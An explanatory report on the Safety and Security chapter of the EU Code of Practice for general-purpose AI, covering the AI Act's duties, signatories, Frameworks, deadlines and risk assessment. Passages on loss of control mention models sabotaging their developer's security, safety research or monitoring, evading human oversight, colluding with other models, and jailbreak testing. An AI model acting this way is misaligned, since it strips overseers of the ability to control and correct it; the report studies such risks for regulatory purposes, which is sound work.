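# Safety and security frameworks under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

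## The AI Act, the Code and the companies bound by it

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ("the Code") is a voluntary rulebook that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that makes a general-purpose AI model. The third, on safety and security, is only for the much smaller group of companies that make the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to document how it assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models, to decide in advance how much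 risk it will accept, and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

Nine of the experts drafted the Safety and Security chapter, in three working groups. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Their vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

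The legal duties come from the AI Act. The Code adds none of its own, and much of the confusion about it comes from conflating the two.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all meet this definition. The model is the trained network itself, and the Act has other rules for an "AI system", such as a chatbot or coding assistant that a company builds around the model.

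Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with large effects on the EU market or on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also "be propagated at scale across the value chain" (Article 3(65), quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu), meaning among everyone who builds on the model or uses it.

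Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the regulator judges with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. It also does so if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because judging capabilities is slow and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has this number, though the Commission may change it when hardware or algorithms improve. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose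 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). At that time the Commission counted only a handful of companies making them.

Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and the Act allows for error in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in that notice that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary of the Commission's guidance, adds that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands.

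The Act covers any "provider" that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55(1), in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

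- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

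That is nearly the full text of Article 55. It does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, how to judge whether an evaluation was good enough, or who inside the company should decide. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is an attempt to supply the detail companies need to act on the article.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

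Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until a model reaches the market. However, the second duty in Article 55(1) covers risks that stem from a model's development, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to managing risk along the entire lifecycle, including development before release. The most natural reading is probably that the duties begin when a company brings a model to market and then also cover how it built the model. The European Commission extends the rules to models that never leave the company if they are used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It is much less clear whether this includes a model that a laboratory uses only to speed up its own research.

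### What a signature is worth

Codes of practice were a late addition to the Act, made during the closed negotiations between the EU institutions at the end of 2023. The idea seems to come from a paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for large models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the resulting Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes and may invite providers to take part.

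Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere" to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, have found the Code adequate, so a signatory can point to its adherence when the AI Office asks how it meets Article 55. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways.

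Signatories to the Code do not receive a "presumption of conformity", although some commentaries say they do. In EU product law, this presumption means that a company that meets a certain standard counts as complying with the law unless the authority shows otherwise. Article 55(2) grants it only for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until a harmonised standard appears, the same paragraph says only that companies "may rely on" codes to demonstrate compliance. In the chapter's list of objectives, Samwald and colleagues recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that follows the Code to the letter has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still find against it.

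In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act. In recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. For that reason they also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding executive decision) and give it "general validity within the Union". That power was in the original Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The Code now rests on the finding of adequacy alone.

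Recital 41 of the amendment cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, but that provision covers companies' EU representatives, so the legislators presumably meant Article 55(2). Article 55(2), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, still refers to "an approved code of practice" although the approval procedure no longer exists. The sensible reading is that a code "assessed as adequate", in the recital's words, now takes the place of an approved one.

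Otherwise the Omnibus changed little for the makers of these models. The threshold in Article 51 and the four duties in Article 55(1) are unchanged. The postponements to December 2027 and August 2028 apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, and not to general-purpose models. The Commission already had exclusive competence over the models. The one other change that matters to these companies is that the AI Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group.

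### Signatories and refusers

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies on the European Commission's first list of signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 that had signed the whole Code. Four are large technology groups (Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft), and five are known chiefly for their language models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha). The other twelve are ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

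Many of the signatories are small or build specialised products, and the Safety and Security chapter matters to them only if they make a model with systemic risk. The most important signatories for this chapter are the frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else. For transparency and copyright it has to prove its compliance in some other way. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

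Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code brings legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures go far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The second complaint has some merit. Signatories undertake, for example, to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to give outside evaluators free access to their models, neither of which Article 55(1) mentions. But Article 56(2) calls for codes that cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" of managing systemic risk, which leaves room for detail. The Code also cannot add to the duties of a company that refuses to sign because, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out, it does not create legally binding obligations.

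A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55(1). It has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not list such means, so the company has to design its own and persuade the regulator that they are adequate. The uncertainty that worries Meta therefore also applies to companies that refuse the Code, and to a greater degree. With no other standard available, the AI Office may well end up informally judging non-signatories against the Code too.

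### Where the idea of a framework came from

The chapter centers on a company document that ties levels of risk to safeguards, an idea older than the Code. In 2023 the evaluation group now called METR proposed that AI developers publish "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first one that September. Companies wrote these voluntary policies themselves and could change them. The policies follow an if-then rule. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests for it as its models grow. It promises that if a model has the capability, a certain safeguard will be in place before the company goes further. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, around the AI summit in Seoul,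 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

### The ten Commitments

The chapter consists of ten Commitments, each of which the drafters broke down into numbered Measures. In outline, signatories undertake to:

1. write, carry out and update a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, and give the AI Office access to it;
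2. identify the systemic risks that stem from the model, and work out scenarios for each;
3. analyse each of those risks through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of harm and monitoring after release;
4. set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed with a model only if it meets them;
5. put in place safety mitigations that withstand attack, for instance attempts to talk a model out of its refusals;
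6. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access or release;
7. send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model, and keep it up to date;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, fund that work and promote a healthy risk culture;
9. track, document and report serious incidents;
10. keep records of how they carry out the chapter, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where systemic risk makes this necessary.

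Commitments 6 and 9 closely follow the Act's duties on cybersecurity and incidents. Most of the others expand the first two duties, to evaluate and to "assess and mitigate", into a full procedure. This is mainly where the drafters had to make choices the legislators had left open.

Many of the Code's Measures leave the standard open by requiring whatever is "appropriate". The Safety and Security chapter's glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ones at the time. The standard can therefore rise as methods improve, without anyone amending the Code, and the handful of companies under supervision can influence how strict it is.

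## Writing the framework and keeping it current

Under Commitment 1, a signatory has to write its Safety and Security Framework (the "Framework") before it releases a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Framework sets the rules by which the company judges all its models, and a Model Report later applies those rules to one model. Because the company writes the rules itself, much of what the AI Office can later hold it to depends on how precisely it has written them.

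The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the chapter's glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Taken literally, this definition requires each signatory to do better than the methods that it and its competitors already accept as best. It seems hard to establish where the forefront lies in a given month. The AI Office will probably use the phrase mainly against companies that have clearly fallen behind.

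### What the document must contain

Measure 1.1 starts with a general requirement. The company has to describe, at a high level, how it assesses and limits systemic risk, including steps it has planned but not yet taken. It must have in mind the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, so a model that only its own staff use also counts. The Framework must then contain:

1. the trigger points at which the company will run quick tests on a model, and the reasons for choosing them;
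2. the criteria by which it will accept or reject a risk, including its systemic risk tiers (measurable levels of risk, defined at least by what a model can do), again with reasons;
3. an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
4. a forecast, for every risk that has tiers, of when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
5. an account of whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
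6. the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
7. the process for updating the Framework and for deciding that an update is final.

Under the Code, a company can describe its safeguards in outline, but it must justify its trigger points and criteria and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind its forecasts. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed that the final Code contains less detail on Frameworks than the drafts did, and suggested that the Commission may be hoping companies will reach their own consensus on what belongs in one.

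The Code only requires a company to disclose outside influence on its decisions. A company that lets no government or other body influence them can say so in one sentence. If a national agency tests its models before release and can object, the company has to describe how that works. It doesn't have to cover the results of independent external evaluators here, because it reports on them elsewhere.

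### A filled-in example

METR, the group behind the idea of responsible scaling policies, has written a template for these frameworks, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written from the point of view of an imaginary AI developer, and anyone may copy it freely. The November 2025 version also covers California's law on frontier AI (SB-53), and a key shows which passages derive from Measure 1.1 and which METR added from other laws or from best practice. METR interprets the general requirement in Measure 1.1 to mean that the company must explain how it will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to protecting the model against theft.

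METR warns that it does not believe its template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. By METR's own judgement, a company that copied the template unchanged would therefore fall short of Commitment 1.

The template is most concrete about when to assess risk. Its imaginary company starts when it begins pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. It then runs quick tests, which can be automated, each time effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles. It tests again after each later phase of training, before it gives the model to new teams or connects it to new tools, before it uses the model for significant internal operations, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. If algorithms stay the same, a training run that grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations doubles three times,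 at 2, 4 and 8 times 10^25, so the company runs the quick tests three times.

At this point METR leaves a placeholder in square brackets where the company should add its justification, which is harder to write than the list of triggers. To show that "every doubling" is more than a convenient interval, the company would need evidence that a model cannot go from clearly safe to dangerous within one doubling. That requires data on how fast the abilities of its own earlier models grew during training.

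METR also filled in tiers and safeguards for most of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The entries below come from the August 2025 version.

| Risk | Sign that a model has reached the tier | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | It solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Strong protection against theft before development; before release, identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitoring, and best-effort refusals and filters |
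| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | It matches, on biological tests, models whose makers had already taken precautions in 2025 | The same kinds of protection in a stricter form; filtered training data; thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak; no public release of the model's weights |
| Loss of control: AI research | It completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Strong protection against theft, including by the model itself; disclosure to governments and the public; an approved safety case before internal use |
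| Loss of control: sabotage | It could undermine the company's own security, safety research or monitoring; METR gives no numerical test | Before internal use, monitoring of the model's reasoning, limited permissions and human oversight of high-stakes decisions |
| Harmful manipulation | Left for the company to define | Left for the company to define |

For the AI research tier, METR wants both a governance board and an outside organisation to approve the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that adopted this would have to describe the outside organisation's part in the decision, because Measure 1.1 covers this kind of influence.

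METR's template is stricter than the Code about timing. Measure 1.1 requires a company to outline the safeguards it would need "once" a model reaches a tier. The template requires protection against theft to be in place before the company develops such a model. This makes sense because a model can be stolen as soon as it exists, and later safeguards can't undo the theft. Filters against misuse can wait until outsiders get access.

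The template leaves harmful manipulation blank, but companies must fill it in because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers. METR had published thresholds to borrow from for biological and cyber risks, but it is much harder to find a measurable level at which persuasion becomes dangerous. Companies will also have to add tiers as models improve. METR notes that a company whose models have already reached the biological tier must add a higher one, since every risk needs at least one tier that the model has not reached. The same applies to the eight-hour thresholds, so a company that adopts them in 2027 should first check whether its models have passed them.

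### Forecasting the next tier

Suppose a company has defined three tiers for cyber offence and its best model is in the second. It must then estimate in its Framework when one of its models will reach the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The company must also make its best efforts to collect relevant information from models it has already released, for instance by watching how users get them to do harder tasks.

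The forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. A company that expects to reach a new tier within a year may have to start rebuilding its security now. The forecasts also let the AI Office prepare for a kind of model that nobody has yet released.

A company does not breach the Code merely by making a wrong forecast. The Code's recitals describe information about a company's future plans as "subject to change". But forecasting an early date can still count against the company. Measure 4.2 requires it to act when a risk is unacceptable, and also when it can reasonably foresee that the risk soon will be. If its own Framework forecasts that a model will pass the next tier in three months, it can hardly argue later that it did not foresee this. Companies therefore have a reason to give late dates or very wide ranges, and the main safeguard is that they must explain their reasoning.

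Measure 1.1 already lets companies use surveys and joint estimates that they produce with other providers. In 2026 the AI Office planned to go further and pool forecasts across companies. The case for pooling is fairly strong because each developer knows its own research well and its competitors' research badly, and a combined forecast should cancel out some of the individual errors. Pooling would also let a company honestly forecast an early date without the public linking that date to the company.

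Each company sets its own tiers, so an average of their answers to "When will you pass your next tier?" would mean very little. The AI Office would need all of them to forecast the same event, such as the first model to solve eight-hour hacking challenges half the time. Confidentiality is also a problem because the Act protects what companies send to the AI Office, but a pooled result reveals some of that information by design. If three companies contribute and one of them sees the average, it can subtract its own figure and work out the average of the other two. Because so few frontier developers fall under the EU's rules, the AI Office would have to publish ranges or add outside forecasters to hide individual answers.

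It is unclear how far the plan has got. CADE's summary of the AI Office's 17 July 2026 meeting with signatories, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), does not mention the forecasts.

### Working out the deadlines

A company must confirm its Framework both within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Confirming a Framework means giving it whatever approvals the company's governance rules require, such as a board vote.

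A company that notifies the Commission on Monday 7 June 2027 and plans to release its model on Monday 26 July must confirm its Framework by 5 July. The deadline is the earlier of four weeks after the notification (5 July) and two weeks before the release (12 July).

Under Measure 1.4, the company then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the Framework. If the company confirms on 5 July, and the day of confirmation does not count, the deadline is Monday 12 July. If the board approves the Framework a week early, on 28 June, the deadline moves to 5 July. The company must provide the full text. Companies may remove passages from a Model Report where national security law requires it, but Measure 1.4 has no such exception for the Framework.

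The release date affects the deadline only if it falls less than six weeks after the notification. If the same company wanted to release its model on 5 July, it would have to confirm the Framework by 21 June, two weeks after notifying.

The first deadline can arrive very early. Under Article 52(1) of the Act, the two weeks for notifying the Commission can start as soon as a company learns that a model will cross the compute threshold. A company planning a very large training run may know this before the run starts, and would then need an approved Framework long before it has a finished model to test. This is one reason the Framework has to include planned measures and forecasts as well as existing practice.

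### Carrying it out and reviewing it

Measure 1.2 requires the company to apply its Framework throughout the life of each model. The company runs its quick tests at the trigger points, monitors the model after release and takes serious incidents into account. If any of these turns up something worrying, it must look more closely or start a full assessment. Even if nothing does, it must carry out a full assessment before release. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may reuse earlier work that is still valid.

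To keep the Framework up to date, Measure 1.3 requires the company to review it at least every 12 months, counting from the release of the model. In the example above, the first review is due by 26 July 2028. When a company has several models on the market, it is not clear which release the 12 months run from, and the safe choice is the earliest.

The company must review its Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it. Such grounds include a planned change to model development that could make a risk unacceptable, or a discovery that weakens a safeguard, such as a new way around the filters. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those that involve a similar model from another company.

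Each review covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company asks whether the Framework's measures suit the risks of its models, as it develops and sells them now and as it expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists and explains every case since the last review in which it did not follow the Framework. If it finds a danger of further lapses, it must also draw up a plan to prevent them. For example, if a team skipped a test at a trigger point because it was short of computing power, the company would have to record and explain the lapse, and would probably have to reserve computing power for the next test.

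A company can pass one test and fail the other, for example by following an outdated Framework perfectly or by having a good one that its staff ignore.

If the review shows that the Framework needs updating, the company updates it without undue delay. Every new version carries a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. The company must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of its confirmation. The review itself does not go to the AI Office automatically, because Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates. The AI Office might therefore read the changelog and never learn about the skipped test. Signatories must keep records of the key decisions in their risk management and produce them on request, but the AI Office would need to know that there was a reason to request them.

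The public sees even less, because any Framework summary that companies publish under Measure 10.2 can leave out commercial secrets and details that would help someone get around their safeguards.

### Who is responsible

A Framework must also contain the company's division of responsibility for systemic risk, which Commitment 8 governs. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means watching over the company's whole system for managing risk. This would normally be the job of a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
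- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves and leading the response to serious incidents. It falls to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments. A chief risk officer could do this.
- **Assurance** means giving the board an informed opinion on whether the whole system is adequate. This would typically come from the head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

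The same person cannot be both the risk owner and the executive in charge of support and monitoring. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. The risk owner is supposed to have that kind of responsibility. A head of research who also signed off on the tests of her teams' models would be checking her own work with a release date to meet.

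The other responsibilities have no equally explicit rule, but the same logic should apply. An internal auditor who had helped run the risk assessments could hardly give the board an independent opinion on them.

The idea comes from other industries, including finance and aviation, where it is known as the "three lines of defence": managers who own the risks, specialists who support and challenge them, and internal auditors who report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed it for AI companies because it was often unclear who in these companies was responsible for risk.

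The separation is not compulsory. Measure 8.1 requires companies to define the four responsibilities and divide them in a way that suits their structure. A company that follows the detailed model, with its separate executives, is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure, though this does not prove compliance with the Act. A company that organises itself differently has to show that its arrangement works equally well. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member, and their board can provide assurance by approving the annual review. The ban on combining monitoring with core business does not seem to apply to them.

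The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets these rules at length. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where clarification was most needed. It examines the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of the wording, and compares the rules with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The report does not amend the Code, and the signatories wrote their first Frameworks without it, but a company that is organised differently from what the checklist describes can now expect the AI Office to ask why.

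A chief risk officer with two employees and no computing power cannot test a frontier model, even if the Framework's organisation chart makes her responsible for doing so. Measure 8.2 therefore requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture. It suggests several signs of one, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

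### How Frameworks go wrong

The most common weakness is probably a Framework so general that the company cannot break it. If a company promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, almost anything it does will be consistent with that promise. An inspector can check a more specific promise against test records, such as a promise not to release a model above a certain tier until thousands of hours of testing have failed to produce a universal jailbreak. METR's template has some vague commitments too. For cyber offence, its imaginary company promises only "best-effort" training of the model to refuse, while for biological weapons the refusals have to be robust.

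The adherence test makes vague rules more attractive, because they let a company report no breaches every year, while precise rules will eventually require it to record one.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms the providers still partly define, and that their definitions are hard to compare. Choices such as when to stop testing affect how safe a model is, yet companies do not have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them.

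Her criticism is right about comparing companies, since two of them can use the word "tier" for very different things. It is less convincing on disclosure to the regulator. Signatories have to justify their trigger points and acceptance criteria in a document that the AI Office reads in full, and on request they must explain why they relied on a particular method. Tiers must also be measurable, so a company that writes unmeasurable ones has breached Measure 4.1 even if it follows its own Framework. This depends on the AI Office sending weak Frameworks back, not just checking whether companies follow them.

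A company can also change a precise rule when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose the company in the example finds on 20 July 2027 that its model has passed a tier for which its safeguards are not ready. It could raise the tier, confirm the new version on Friday 23 July and release the model the following Monday. The AI Office would not have to receive the new version until 30 July, four days after the release. Measure 1.1 requires companies to confirm "the Framework" at least two weeks before release, which may be meant to prevent this, but it is unclear whether the deadline applies to later updates. The company would still have to justify the new tier on its merits and give its reasons in the changelog, but the AI Office might not see them until the model was on the market.

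## Identifying and measuring systemic risks

Once a company has its Framework, it has to apply the rules to a particular model. Under Commitments 2 and 3, the company decides which systemic risks the model poses, describes how each could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides separately, under Commitment 4, whether the risks are acceptable.

### Which risks enter the assessment

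Under Measure 2.1, four risks enter every assessment, whatever the company thinks of its model. Any others enter only if the company finds them in a search of its own. Appendix 1.4 defines the four specified systemic risks roughly as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for a malicious actor to build a weapon.
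- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

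A company can't drop one of the Code's specified systemic risks because its model seems weak in that area. A model that is no help with chemistry still needs a CBRN analysis, though the analysis could be short because the recitals make the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

The open search begins with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company lists the risks of these types that could stem from its model and be systemic. It must draw on a set of examples that goes well beyond the four specified risks, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office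 or the Act's scientific panel.

The company then filters the list. To stay on it, a risk must have all three elements of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which Appendix 1.2 calls essential characteristics: a specific link to high-impact capabilities, a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. Six other characteristics count in favour of including a risk:

- it grows with the model's capabilities;
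- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other risks;
- it is hard to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Companies also look at where a risk might come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as colluding with other models. Another 13 entries cover the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and its number of users. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which compares existing benchmarks with the Code's lists, describes the capabilities and propensities as ones developers must evaluate. That seems too strong, because the appendix lists them as "potential" sources of systemic risk that companies use to identify risks. A company therefore has to consider all of them but needs to test only those relevant to the risks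 it has identified.

### When a company finds nothing

The filter's hardest requirement is that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the chapter regard this as the core of the definition. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they urged the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

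A company can exclude the risk that its model will discriminate when employers use it to screen job applications, on the grounds that much weaker models discriminate too and the risk is therefore not specific to frontier models. It can exclude hateful text for the same reason. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to exclude, because people may find it harder to stop using a model that converses better and remembers more, though a company could argue either way.

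A company also has less work to do if it finds no risks beyond the specified four, because each risk on the final list needs its own scenarios, evaluations, estimates and acceptance criteria and, in most cases, testing by outsiders before release.

The company must still search for other risks, because its Model Report has to describe how it looked for them and justify its conclusions about which ones stem from the model. In cases of doubt, it must interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. It must also take into account any information the AI Office sends it about a neglected risk. But Measure 2.1 sets no minimum number of findings, and a company that has considered a risk and given a plausible reason for excluding it will be hard to fault.

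In practice, the search for other risks may add little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code, covers only the four specified risks. It defines systemic risk as severe harm, and its examples are incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The document is also OpenAI's framework under California's frontier AI law, which may explain these figures. Mass discrimination or surveillance would rarely reach them, since neither has to kill anyone or destroy property. OpenAI's confidential version may give more detail on how it excluded other risks.

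The European institutions seem to expect providers to consider more than the four specified risks. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights alongside them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the Code's approach a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. It notes that the specified list hardly mentions those rights except under harmful manipulation. The compromise left them to the open-ended search for other risks, where their weight depends on how the AI Office interprets the word "specific".

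### How a scenario shapes a test

For each risk it has identified, the company must develop scenarios that describe how the risk might materialise. Measure 2.2 is a single sentence and lets the company decide the number of scenarios and their level of detail, subject to the usual requirement that both be "appropriate". Much of the later work depends on these scenarios. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), by researchers from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house research service), interprets the Code as requiring evaluations that target specific risks, as characterised by scenarios, and that match how people will use the model.

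The definition of harmful manipulation covers very different events. A political consultancy could use a model to run thousands of fake accounts in the weeks before an election, with each account holding a long private conversation with one voter. A foreign intelligence service could use the same model to manipulate a single official who is about to award a defence contract.

A test for the election scenario needs ordinary people, multi-turn conversations and a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points on a question where opinion is evenly split, at the conventional 5% significance level, the company needs about 9,800 people in each group. It should also ask them again some weeks later, since a change of mind that fades before polling day would matter less. The consultancy has a modest budget, so the testers can limit themselves to good prompts and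 light fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples).

None of this helps much with the official, because an average over thousands of strangers is a poor guide to how one person would respond. The testers would do better with simulations in which experienced negotiators play the official and the model has a detailed file on that person. They would also have to put far more work into bringing out the model's abilities, because an intelligence service would. A set of questions asking the model to write persuasive essays would take far fewer resources, but it would test neither scenario properly.

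OpenAI takes a different view of this risk, calling its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". It believes that monitoring after release may address many of the dangers better than evaluations before release. This is plausible because an influence campaign depends on accounts, money and reach, and a company may learn more from watching misuse than from a laboratory study. But the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations for every specified risk in the full assessment, which must take place before release. Monitoring can supplement these evaluations but probably cannot replace them.

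### From information to an estimate

Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse each risk in several ways, which can overlap.

The company gathers information that isn't tied to its own model, for instance from published research, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews or surveys of people affected by AI models. It chooses which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them. For cyber offence, it might learn which kinds of attack criminals already automate and which steps still require skilled people. The company must use what it learns to design its evaluations, so here it would test the steps that still require skill.

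Measure 3.2 lists several types of evaluation, including question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks and red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing. It also lists human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a dangerous trait so that researchers can study it. For weapons work that is too secret to test directly, a company may use harmless proxy tasks. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test only finds what its designers thought to look for.

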